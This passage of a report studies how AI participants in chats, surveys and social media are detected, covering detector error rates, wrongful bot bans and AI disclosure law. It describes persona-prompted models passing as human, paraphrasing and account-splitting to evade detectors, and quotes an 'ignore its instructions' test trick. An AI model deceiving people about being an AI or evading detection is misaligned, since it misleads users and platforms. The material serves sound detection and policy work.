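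The old system has to remain available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 between the two tests, but anyone can keep a copy of LLaMa because Meta released its weights. ELIZA will always be available too, but it differs so much from current models that it mainly shows whether judges are paying attention.

Results with and without a persona prompt need to be tracked separately. A persona prompt written for one model may not suit the next, so it's worth testing both the original wording and the best prompt that someone can write for the new model in a fixed amount of time. A tester needs nearly 400 games per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 60%.

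### Why the published tests are not a series

The live chat tests changed the format, time limit, judges and prompts along with the model. Early tests of language models gave judges one partner at a time, and later ones had them compare a person and an AI side by side. The time limit rose from two minutes to five and then 15. The judges were players of a free online game in one test and students or paid participants in others.

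These differences can matter more than which model is tested. Judges had a d′ of about 0.34 against GPT-4 in five-minute chats, but about 2.7 against GPT-4-Turbo in the New Zealand test with no time limit. That gap is larger than the gap between ELIZA and GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt in the five-minute games.

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected data from 636 people and 37 AI agents and ran 72,191 tests with human and AI judges. Because the systems were compared on the same tasks, the results are better evidence of a trend than a collection of unrelated studies. But conversation was only one of six tasks, which also included describing images and estimating colours, so a narrower overall gap doesn't necessarily mean that AI participants have become harder to detect in a chat.

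### How human a model can seem when told to

Ordinary judges already could not pick out the human in a short chat when the model had a persona prompt. This was true of LLaMa, a 2024 model, in both of Jones and Bergen's tests. Such tests can therefore measure little further progress in newer models.

A higher win rate doesn't always mean better imitation, since a perfect imitation of the people in the test would win only 50% of its games. GPT-5 won 59% and GPT-4.5 won 73%, so GPT-5 may have been closer to an average person even though it fooled fewer judges. In Dolan (2026), *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness". An impersonator would presumably prefer the higher win rate, but the distance of d′ from zero, in either direction, is more useful for studying how closely models resemble people.

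To measure further progress, testers will need trained judges or much longer contact.

### How human a model seems by default

There is less evidence about models that haven't been told to play a character. Even Jones and Bergen's basic prompt told models to pass as human. The 15-minute test used only the persona prompt, so it can't show how GPT-5 would do without that prompt.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to measuring a valid trend. They used the same stories, format and question for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and didn't tell either model to imitate people. Their d′ values imply that when people were asked to find the AI's answer, their accuracy fell from about 75% with GPT-4 to 65% with GPT-5. When they were asked to find the person's answer, it fell from about 71% to 55%.

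Zhao and colleagues distinguish between two explanations for such a fall in accuracy. The texts may contain less evidence of who wrote them, or judges may use that evidence less well. Both seem to have happened, since GPT-5's answers differed less from people's, and many judges still relied on length, which was by then an outdated clue.

This comparison covers only two models and short written answers. The later judges didn't see the GPT-4 answers, which would have given the two rounds of judging a common reference point. The human answers in the GPT-5 comparison were also new, so the people's writing may have changed as well as the model's.

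### How well software keeps up

In the Inverse Turing Bench results, the best language-model judges were newer than the models they judged, so Hager and colleagues recommend testing judges on models of their own generation. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models from three generations. Each model wrote 1,000 texts, typically 150 to 300 words long, and then judged all the models' texts and 1,000 human ones, one at a time.

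| Generation of the judges | Hit rate, 2023–early 2024 writers | Hit rate, 2024–25 writers | Hit rate, 2026 writers | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–early 2024 | 15.9% | 16.7% | 18.1% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 60.1% | 60.4% | 51.9% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 92.8% | 93.9% | 86.6% | 3.6% |

Whether detection got harder depends on whether the judge is allowed to improve. The judges from 2024–25 and 2026 both caught fewer texts by the 2026 models than by older ones. But when each generation of models judged its own texts, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 and then 2.9, so detection by contemporary software became much easier, at least for these texts.

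The models weren't told to disguise their style, so these results are weak evidence of how detectable an AI participant with a persona prompt would be. The human texts came from a public dataset, and newer models may have seen some of them in training, which could have helped them avoid mistaking human texts for AI ones. Familiarity with their own writing doesn't explain the improvement, because only four of the 15 models were reliably better at detecting their own texts than those of other models from their generation. Three were reliably worse, and the other eight showed no clear difference.

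An October 2026 news report, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026), seems to suggest the opposite. In it, seven chatbots acting as judges identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. That count alone doesn't show how well the chatbots could tell AI participants from people. The oldest judges in the table also missed most AI texts, largely because they called nearly everything human.

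Someone has to update trained classifiers when new models appear. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, studied what happens if nobody does. They had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. They then trained detectors on different sets of versions and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

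Detectors trained on the model version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of rewrites from 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% from GPT-5 and 3.8% from Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

Detectors trained on the latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of rewrites by the older GPT-4, so detectors' failures on newer models don't mean that those models wrote more like people. Detection mostly carried over between versions with similar vocabularies, whichever company made them. Comparing a new model's word frequencies with those of earlier models could therefore show early that a detector needs checking.

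Training on every version helps, but both ways of doing it have drawbacks. A set of 23 detectors, one for each version, caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed about a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

The commercial detector Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts as AI-written. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, and its miss rate had no significant relationship with release date. GPT-5's rewrites were the easiest for Pangram to detect, but among the hardest for detectors trained only on earlier OpenAI models. A commercial detector may also become unavailable during a long series of tests. Pangram retired the tested version at the end of September 2026.

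### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examines whether models could eventually become so human-like that no detector would work. It derives a limit on how well any detector can perform, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI output. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that a person's text falls in the set and the chance that an AI's text does. It is 0 if people and the AI produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

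A detector flags some set of texts, so its hit rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV. Adding up the highest possible hit rate over all false alarm rates gives the limit on the area under the curve:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.1, AUC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is only a little better than guessing. At the same TV, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of AI texts.

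The formula is not in dispute, but it is much less certain that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models can bring it closer to zero. Their evidence comes from artificial data and from four sizes of GPT-2, for which they sorted all tokens into five groups to make the calculation manageable. GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, whereas developers train chatbots further to be helpful and polite, which may move their default style away from ordinary human writing.

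Detector results also give a lower bound on TV. The detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught 97.4% of them with a false alarm rate of about 1%, so TV between those rewrites and the human abstracts was at least about 0.96. For the AI teammates in the ten-minute chats, the classifier's AUC of 0.983 implies a TV of at least about 0.8.

An operator can deliberately try to reduce total variation (TV). When Sadasivan and colleagues used another model to reword AI passages, the AUC of one kind of statistical detector fell from 0.965 to 0.252. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually rated human passages as more AI-like than the reworded ones, so its scores still separated the two groups, but in the wrong direction. A detector built for reworded text might have done better.

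### How evidence adds up over many messages

The limit applies to all the text the detector sees at once. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a low limit for one message is therefore too pessimistic, because a detector can often collect more messages from the same source. A social media account may have hundreds of posts. If the messages are independent and the AI's writing differs at all from people's, TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as the collection grows. Halving TV for a single message roughly quadruples the number of messages needed for the same accuracy.

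Suppose a detector has a d′ of 0.3 for a single message, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58. If it adds its scores for 25 independent messages, the average score difference between AI participants and people becomes 25 times as large, but the random variation grows only fivefold because independent fluctuations partly cancel out. This raises d′ fivefold to 1.5, and AUC to about 0.86. With 100 messages, d′ would be 3 and AUC about 0.98.

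Some real results fit this rule quite well. Zhou and Rui's classifier was 88% accurate after one exchange. Given that figure, the rule predicts about 95% after two exchanges and 99% after four, close to the 94% and 98% they measured. In an experiment by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, however, using two passages instead of one raised AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. The rule predicts only about 0.81, so some of that gain probably came from something else, such as the way they built the pairs.

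However, messages from one account are rarely independent. Someone who writes formally in one message probably does so in the next, and may look like an AI in all of them. If the scores of messages by the same writer have a correlation of just 0.1, 25 messages give a d′ of about 0.8 instead of 1.5, and an AUC of 0.72. Adding more messages would never raise AUC above about 0.75, because averaging over a person's messages doesn't remove the effect of their usual style.

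Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues also analyse dependent messages and conclude that detection is still possible with a larger sample. But they assume that the messages fall into independent groups, such as topics. A personal style that runs through every topic breaks this assumption. New kinds of evidence, such as posting times, would then help more than additional text.

More messages also don't help a judge who misreads the evidence. A judge who takes slang as a sign of a human will only become more confident that an AI participant is human if its persona prompt tells it to use slang. This may be one reason Jones and Bergen's judges did no better than chance even in the 15-minute games.

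The argument that more text makes detection easier mostly doesn't apply to short-lived accounts. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a review of the field, notes that the original limit doesn't account for the number and length of the available texts. But the operator often controls both. Someone who wants to post 25 comments can use 25 new accounts instead of one, which leaves the detector with an AUC of 0.58 for each account. Detectors can combine the evidence only if they can tell that the accounts belong together, which group-level methods on social media try to do. Similarly, a detector may have only two or three sentences from a survey respondent who never returns.

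### Speech and video

Speech has no proper series of measurements across successive models either. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, found that listeners correctly identified AI-generated voices about 60% of the time. That hit rate would imply a d′ of about 0.5 if listeners also mistook 40% of real voices for AI, or about 1.1 if they mistook 20%. Listeners also judged a cloned voice and the real one to be the same person about 80% of the time.

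*Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 56 papers, found that people's average accuracy was about 62% for audio and 57% for video. These averages combine different generations of software and different tasks, so they are no better than the chat results for showing whether detection is getting harder.

Judging a recording also differs from taking part in a call, where the judge can ask the other party to do something unexpected. People may not use this advantage much. In *RealityTest* (2026), 784 people read or heard part of an imagined conversation and gave the reply they would use to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 4.5% of spoken replies asked the other party to show an ability that might separate people from AI, compared with 14.5% of written ones.

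A year-by-year series should be easier to build for recordings than for live chats. A tester can store a set of human and AI recordings and play some of them to new judges every year alongside recordings from the latest systems. If the judges' accuracy on the old recordings stays the same while their accuracy on the new ones falls, the software has probably become more convincing.

### When people start to sound like AI

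Detection can also get harder because people change how they write. Nakajima and Mizuno cite estimates that language models had modified up to 22% of the content of computer science papers by September 2024, and at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published that year. These estimates rely largely on changes in word use, so they can't fully separate chatbot-edited text from text by people who have picked up words that chatbots often use.

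Speech offers clearer evidence than writing, because people can't easily have a chatbot edit what they say in conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that speakers used words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", noticeably more often after its release. Some may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot helped write. A few words are also a small part of a person's style, so this is weak evidence that people are becoming hard to tell from AI overall.

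Even a small shift could matter for a detector that relies on those words, because people who adopt them would set off more false alarms even if the models hadn't changed. Nakajima and Mizuno's human abstracts date from 2009 to 2018, so the false alarm rate for people writing now may be higher than the 1% they found.

A long-running series of detection tests needs new human samples in every round as well as a fixed set of old ones. If a detector flags the new samples more often than the old ones, either people's style has changed or a chatbot wrote some of them. Collecting at least some of the new samples in person, without access to AI, would help distinguish these two explanations.

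## Acting on a detector's verdict

Whether a false alarm rate of 1% is acceptable depends on how many participants are AI and on what happens to the people flagged by mistake. Tests of detectors usually report only error rates, so whoever acts on the flags has to work out how many will be wrong.

### From error rates to wrong flags

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 responses to a survey come from AI agents, a base rate of 1%. A detector will catch some of the 100 and wrongly flag some of the other 9,900. Precision, the share of flagged responses that really are AI, is then:

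precision = (100 × hit rate) ÷ (100 × hit rate + 9,900 × false alarm rate)

Because people outnumber agents by 99 to one here, even a small false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

Prolific's checker for AI agents flagged none of 124 human surveys, but its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. If the true rate is f, the chance that all 124 people pass is (1 − f)^124. At 2.4%, this chance is about one in 20, the usual cut-off for a 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of people tested gives approximately the same bound.

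If the checker catches all 100 agents but has a false alarm rate of 2.4%, it will also flag about 237 people, and only 30% of the flagged responses will be AI. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it will flag about ten people, and 91% of the flagged responses will be AI. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run the checker on about 3,000 people without a false alarm.

Haycraft Mee (2026) reports in *Introducing authenticity checks* that Prolific has run the checker on more than a million submissions and flagged 0.04% of them. Even if every flag was wrong, the false alarm rate on these submissions was about 0.04%, far below the 2.4% that the small test allowed.

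The figure doesn't show that the flags are right. It amounts to about 400 flags per million submissions, and if the false alarm rate is just 0.02%, half of them are mistakes. The company says the checker's flags were correct 100% of the time in testing, but AI completed half of the surveys in that test. Checking a sample of the flagged submissions against other evidence would be more informative than another balanced test.

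*Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) gives the results of other checks in the same test. The last two columns of the table show the precision calculated from these results, first for a survey in which half of the responses are AI, then for one in which 1% are.

| Check | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged | Precision, 50% AI | Precision, 1% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% | 96% | 19% |
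| reCAPTCHA score | 96% | 7% | 93% | 12% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% | 78% | 3% |
| Attention questions | 32% | 14% | 70% | 2% |

The human participants had the highest approval ratings on Prolific, so less practised people might fail more often.

Gordon recommends using several checks together, but the result depends on how they are combined. Flagging anyone who fails either mouse tracking or reCAPTCHA would catch nearly every agent but wrongly flag about 11% of people. Flagging only those who fail both would catch about 90% of agents and wrongly flag about 0.3% of people, which raises precision to about three-quarters when 1% of participants are agents. This assumes that the two checks fail people for unrelated reasons, but someone who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse might fail both for that reason.

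Prolific also has a checker for people who get AI help with written answers. It looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs, and the company reports a precision of 98.7% and a false alarm rate of 0.6%. If only 1% of answers involve AI help, the share of submissions Guntuku found, precision can't exceed 63% at that false alarm rate, even if the checker catches every case. Haycraft Mee warns that the checker will unfairly flag people whose task requires them to consult other sources.

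The same detector can be reliable on one platform and useless on another. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports flags on 11–16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. All the flags on the other platforms could be false alarms. If people on MTurk trigger false alarms no more often than people on those platforms, at least nine in ten of the MTurk flags are correct.

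### Estimating how many participants are AI

Sometimes the question is how common AI participants are, rather than which ones they are. Counting flags gives the wrong answer, because the flagged share mixes AI participants the detector caught with people it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives a correction:

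true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false alarm rate)

If a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2% flags 6% of accounts, the estimated share of AI accounts is (6 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2), or about 4.5%. Flagging one more percentage point of accounts would raise the estimate by only 1.1 points.

The correction fails with human judges. The unwarned teammates in the experiment by Yan and colleagues had a hit rate of 31.7% and a false alarm rate of 27.6%, so the correction divides by a difference of only 4.1 points. Each extra point in the flagged share therefore raises the estimate by about 24 points. With 1,000 judgements, chance alone could move the estimate by nearly 70 points in either direction. Getting it to within five points would take almost 190,000 independent judgements, even if both rates were known exactly. But the teammates' result was compatible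 with guessing, so the true difference could be zero, in which case the formula has no answer. Asking users which accounts they think are bots is therefore a very poor way to measure how many bots there are.

Software can fail in a similar way if its error rates come from the wrong population. Gallwitz and Kreil ran Botometer on known people and known bots in May 2019. It flagged 10.5% of NASA-related accounts, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 21.9% of UN Women staff as bots. It caught 64% of one list of bots and 39% of another. Suppose it flags 20% of the accounts in a new sample. Correcting for errors with the NASA rate and the 64% detection rate gives an estimated bot share of about 18%. The Reuters rate and the 39% detection rate give about 11%. The UN Women rate gives a negative share, which is impossible and would mean that the rate doesn't fit the sample.

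Gallwitz and Kreil object more broadly that estimating the share of bots this way is circular. The best threshold for a classifier depends on how common bots are, so a researcher who expects many will choose a low threshold and find many. An earlier study, using an unusually high threshold, counted 9.9% of German political parties' followers as bots in 2017. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it in May 2019, the same threshold gave 51.8% and the usual, lower one gave 67%.

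The objection is decisive against raw counts of detected bots, but weaker against counts corrected for the detector's error rates. The correction doesn't require knowing the share of bots in advance, and it works at any threshold that separates bots from humans reasonably well. It does require error rates measured at that threshold, with the same version of the tool, on accounts like those in the sample, and social media researchers rarely have these.

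### People mistaken for bots

Most reports of wrongful flags come from the people affected, and platforms seldom confirm the reason. The reports show what kinds of behaviour put people at risk of being wrongly flagged, but not how often it happens.

People who post a lot can be mistaken for bots. Truthdig's *Speed-Tweeting Human ‘Bots’ Swept Up in Election Crackdown* describes Nina Tomasieski, a 70-year-old grandmother who tweeted often in support of Donald Trump. According to CBS News (2018), she learned to stay under roughly 100 tweets an hour, avoid profanity and vary her subjects to seem less like a bot. A bot's operator could easily make the same changes. A fan of the band BTS told MEL Magazine that she thought Twitter had suspended her because she posted similar material 20 or 30 times a day, though Twitter never confirmed this.

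Rarely posting can also put an account at risk. In spring 2026, X suspended many accounts for "inauthentic" behaviour. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that many affected users said they had only liked or reposted things, or kept a quiet private account. *X's Big Bot Purge* describes people who lost private accounts they had used for years to collect pornography. An account that reposts but never writes may look like one created to inflate other accounts' popularity.

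Language and nationality can also affect who is wrongly flagged. The makers of the detector Bot Sentinel said in 2020 that it wrongly flagged non-English accounts more often because they had trained it on English tweets. In 2018, a Reddit user complained that the site had put three of their accounts on a list of 944 suspected of links to a Russian propaganda operation, explaining, "I just happen to be from Russia" (Global Voices, 2018). Ng and colleagues recommend training data that represents each demographic group fairly, so that errors don't fall mainly on one language or type of post, although balanced data doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

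A detector's developers may treat prominent people better than ordinary users. In April 2018, Botometer flagged 47% of US Congress members on Twitter as bots. A year later it flagged 0.4%. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added the members to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the improvement would have done little for ordinary users with similar habits.

### Choosing a response

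An operator needs to be more certain when a mistake would do more harm. If an operator considers wrongly banning one person as bad as leaving nine AI participants in place, bans are worthwhile only when more than 90% of them are correct. Asking someone to confirm a phone number does much less harm, so it can be reasonable even when most of those asked are human.

| Evidence | Reasonable response | Cost to a person flagged by mistake |
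|---|---|---|
| One weak sign, such as a text detector's flag on a few messages | Keep watching | Little, if nobody else sees the flag |
| Several signs that might share a cause | Slow the account down or limit its reach | Fewer readers, perhaps without knowing why |
| A strong score that nobody has checked | Ask for proof that a person is there | A few minutes, or more for someone without a phone |
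| A failed request for proof, plus separate evidence | Suspend the service concerned | Loss of that service until an appeal succeeds |
| Evidence that a reviewer has confirmed and the user has had a chance to answer | Ban the account | Contacts, records and sometimes income |

Asking flagged participants to prove they are human can make an imprecise detector usable. In the survey example with a false alarm rate of 2.4%, the detector flagged 100 agents and 237 people. If 90% of those agents fail this second check and 98% of the people pass it, about 90 agents and five people remain flagged, and precision rises from 30% to 95%. The gain is smaller if the second check relies on the same evidence as the detector, or if many people can't complete it.

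In February 2018, Twitter locked some accounts until their owners confirmed a phone number to show that a human was behind them, according to Fortune (2018). Truthdig reports that Twitter challenged nearly 10 million accounts that May, up from 3.2 million in September 2017, and acknowledged that there would be some false positives.

A public label can also harm real people who are mistaken for bots. In 2020, Twitter gave this risk as a reason for not simply labelling bots. It preferred to judge an account's whole behaviour and act against manipulation, whether or not the account was automated. This approach avoids punishing harmless automation, but it can't enforce a rule requiring AI participants to identify themselves.

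The threshold affects reviewers' workload as well as how many people are at risk. In one game studied by Son and Kim, the recommended setting flagged an average of 92 characters a day before GPT-4o reviewed them, and the loosest setting flagged 512. Characters flagged together at the loosest setting had much less similar login patterns, which suggests that it flagged many unrelated players.

Researchers can also reduce AI use without a detector. Haycraft Mee reports that in Prolific's internal tests, reminding participants in the question not to use AI reduced AI use by 61%. Reminders won't stop participants who are determined to cheat, but they carry no risk of a false accusation.

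### Review and appeals

Human review helps only if the reviewer has evidence that people can interpret. NC's staff have movement charts and trading records. But a moderator who sees only a short chat may do no better than guessing, and one who also sees the detector's score may just agree with it.

In November 2026, Google disabled software developer Noah Dunnagan's account. Google's notice said the account "might have been created by a computer program or a bot", according to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. He lost access to his email and photos as well as the coding tool he was using. Google restored the account within a day and called the suspension a mistake by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts.

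Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, points out that Dunnagan had a viral post and the attention of someone at Google DeepMind, whereas most people have only the appeal form. Google promised to let more users resolve suspensions by text message. It also said that when someone misuses one of its AI tools, it normally gives a warning and then disables only that tool. Warning users first and disabling only one tool would limit the damage from false alarms, but this is harder to do when the whole account is suspected of being hijacked.

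An appeal should also prevent the same mistake from happening again. Bureaucracy Times' *Truth Social Said Its Bot Detector Mistakenly Banned Us* (2026) reports that after the social network Truth Social reinstated the small publication's account, the publication posted the platform's explanation of the error. About a minute later, the platform banned it again and sent an identical email. A second appeal also succeeded, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Truth Social’s Bots Keep Banning Us for Being a Bot* (2026). This is one party's account, but a platform could easily avoid such a fault by requiring new evidence or a human decision before its detector bans an account that has just won an appeal.

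Appeals offer little protection if another automated system decides them on the same evidence. After X's suspensions in March 2026, PiunikaWeb reported that users' appeals were rejected almost instantly, and that one person had been locked out of an account with 249,000 followers for more than four months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people whom Meta's AI has banned by mistake can often appeal only to AI.

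In one of the Meta cases, Camille Hanson, an English teacher, ran accounts with her husband that had nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud, not of being a bot, and a week after she appealed, it told her that no further review was possible. Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many mistakes remain or how many are corrected on appeal.

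The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of a detector's errors. Many wrongly banned people never appeal, and some bot operators do. A platform would have to investigate a random sample of its bans, including uncontested ones, to estimate the errors properly.

### Who can enforce a rule by detection

| Who | What they can observe | What they usually can't observe | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
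| Platform | Posts, logins, devices, payments, appeals | What users do elsewhere, such as copying from a chatbot | Challenge, restrict or ban accounts |
| Outside researcher | Public posts and profiles, and test accounts they run | Logins and most removed accounts | Report suspicions and publish estimates |
| Regulator | Published figures and any records the law lets it demand | Most activity as it happens | Audit or penalise the platform |

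Only the platform can routinely combine a detector's score with login records and a request for proof, so it is the only one of the three that can sensibly enforce a rule against individual accounts. The rule still has to target behavior the platform can detect. PiunikaWeb reports that in February 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that accounts without a human tapping on the screen could be suspended. X can at least look for signs that software is operating an account. In July it removed 42,000 accounts that had used chatbots to automate replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). If a person copies a reply from a chatbot and posts it by hand, the platform's records may show nothing unusual.

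Regulators can learn little from large removal figures about how well a platform detects AI. X told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024, mostly for spam and manipulation, according to The Daily Perspective's *X Claims Massive Purge of 800 Million Bot Accounts in 2024* (2026). If one suspension in a thousand was a mistake, X suspended 800,000 legitimate accounts. The figure also doesn't show how many bots X missed. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter’s bot problem?* (2022) notes that companies, researchers and journalists define bots differently, so their counts may differ even when nobody has made a mistake.

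A regulator could ask for more useful figures. Test accounts run by an independent body would give a hit rate for known kinds of AI participant. Investigating a random sample of ordinary accounts with the platform's private records would help to estimate the false alarm rate, and a large enough sample would allow a breakdown by language. The regulator could then judge the platform's system without having to decide whether any particular user was a bot.

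A detector that is too unreliable to justify bans can still be useful in an audit. If 30% of flagged responses are from AI, compared with 1% of all responses, an auditor who reviews flagged responses will find AI 30 times as often as one who picks responses at random. The auditor will spend time on wrong flags, but the people wrongly flagged need not face any consequences.

A low flag rate doesn't prove that there are few AI participants. Prolific's checker flagged 0.04% of submissions. If it catches every agent, at most 0.04% of submissions came from agents. If it catches only one in ten of some new kind of agent, the true share could be 0.4%. An auditor therefore needs to keep testing the detector on new agents and to review some responses it didn't flag.

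Detection alone can justify automatic enforcement when the false alarm rate is known to be low among people like those affected, most flags are correct given the actual share of AI participants, and mistakes do little harm and can be reversed quickly. Excluding a response from a survey's results while still paying the participant could meet these conditions. Banning someone for undisclosed AI use because of how their messages read would not meet them. Text alone can't show whether someone wrote a message with a chatbot's help or handed over the whole account. In such cases, a flag is a reason to look for other evidence.

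## Relying on disclosure and on proof of identity

Detection would matter much less if AI participants were open about what they are. Disclosure can take three forms:

- The operator gives notice, for example with a label on the account or a message at the start of a call.
- The model says that it is an AI when someone asks.
- The software puts a machine-readable mark in its output, such as a watermark, for other software to find.

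A notice that a participant is an AI reaches people who would never think to ask, but an operator who wants to deceive them can leave it out. A participant's answer about whether it is an AI helps only people who ask, and only if it is true. People can't see a machine-readable mark, so it helps them only if the platform or another program looks for it. A mark also shows where a text came from, not who runs the account, so a person who pastes in marked text could look like an AI participant.

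### What the law requires and of whom

The EU's main disclosure rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer or run it under their own name, from deployers, who use a system for more than personal purposes. California's BOT Act has applied since July 2019 to people who use bots. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 50* and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, and leaves out the AI Act's exemptions for criminal investigations.

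| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider of a system meant to interact with people | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with an AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Put a machine-readable mark in the output | Help with standard editing |
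| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer | Label deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |
| BOT Act | Anyone who uses a bot to mislead people in California | Disclose that it is a bot | Covers only deception meant to promote a sale or influence an election |

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain how to apply Article 50. They would take effect only after translation and formal adoption, according to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now has the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

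The guidelines list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves. They exclude fixed automatic replies, which don't count as AI, and AI-drafted messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent. Article 50(1) therefore depends mostly on whether a person is conducting the conversation, unlike the marking rule, which covers text produced by a machine. Platforms that only host other people's content have no duties under Article 50, although the guidelines encourage them to preserve marks and labels.

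The exception for obvious cases applies only when a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, and the European Commission limits it to cases that leave almost no doubt. Knowing that chatbots exist doesn't mean that people recognise one when they meet it. The guidelines exempt AI characters in single-player games, where no other person could be taking part, but the same reasoning wouldn't cover an AI teammate in a multiplayer game. Since people often fail to notice undisclosed AI, the exception should rarely apply in a mixed population.

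One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice probably need reminders too. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the program an "assistant". The guidelines also require providers to make sure the system identifies itself when someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

An AI system that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research is exempt from having to identify itself as an AI. One of the guidelines' examples is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. The exemption doesn't override research ethics or data protection law, and it doesn't cover other uses of the same system. It may not apply to a tester who uses an ordinary commercial chatbot.

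The BOT Act is much narrower. It defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or almost all, not the result of a person, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1001*. The Act applies only if the user intends to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and so promote a sale or influence a vote. The covert comments on r/changemyview would probably have fallen outside it, because they were not meant to sell anything or win votes. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) overstates the Act by describing it as requiring disclosure from any bot that communicates with a person in California.

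A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have extended the Act to almost any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. These bots would have had to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a rule covering harmless bots as well as deceptive ones would violate freedom of speech, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025). The committee considered this debatable, since bots could still discuss anything as long as they said they were bots. The bill stalled in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

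Fines under Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The marking rule has only just taken full effect, because systems already on the market in August had until 2 December to comply. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that a code of practice generally calls for providers to use several layers of marking. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation of the BOT Act, but Perkins Coie (2019) notes that the Act doesn't allow private lawsuits. A separate California law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, allows them.

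Published cases of Article 50 or the BOT Act being enforced against undisclosed bots are hard to find. Article 50 has been in effect for only four months, but the BOT Act has been in effect for more than seven years.

### What happens when people ask

A duty to answer truthfully protects only people who ask. *RealityTest*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, measured what people ask and how models answer. The researchers first surveyed 503 people in the UK, 63% of whom had been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI. Most of these cases involved customer service. The researchers added Reddit reports of rarer situations, such as scams and online dating, and used both sources to write realistic scenarios.

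The 784 people who then responded to these scenarios came from 49 countries and gave 3,152 replies in five languages.

| Kind of reply | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" | 30.9% |
| Question about personal life or background | "Are you married?" | 18.0% |
| Request to show an ability | "Can we video call?" | 10.7% |
| Trick that exploits a known weakness | Telling it to ignore its instructions | 3.2% |
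| No explicit attempt to find out | Ending the conversation | 37.3% |

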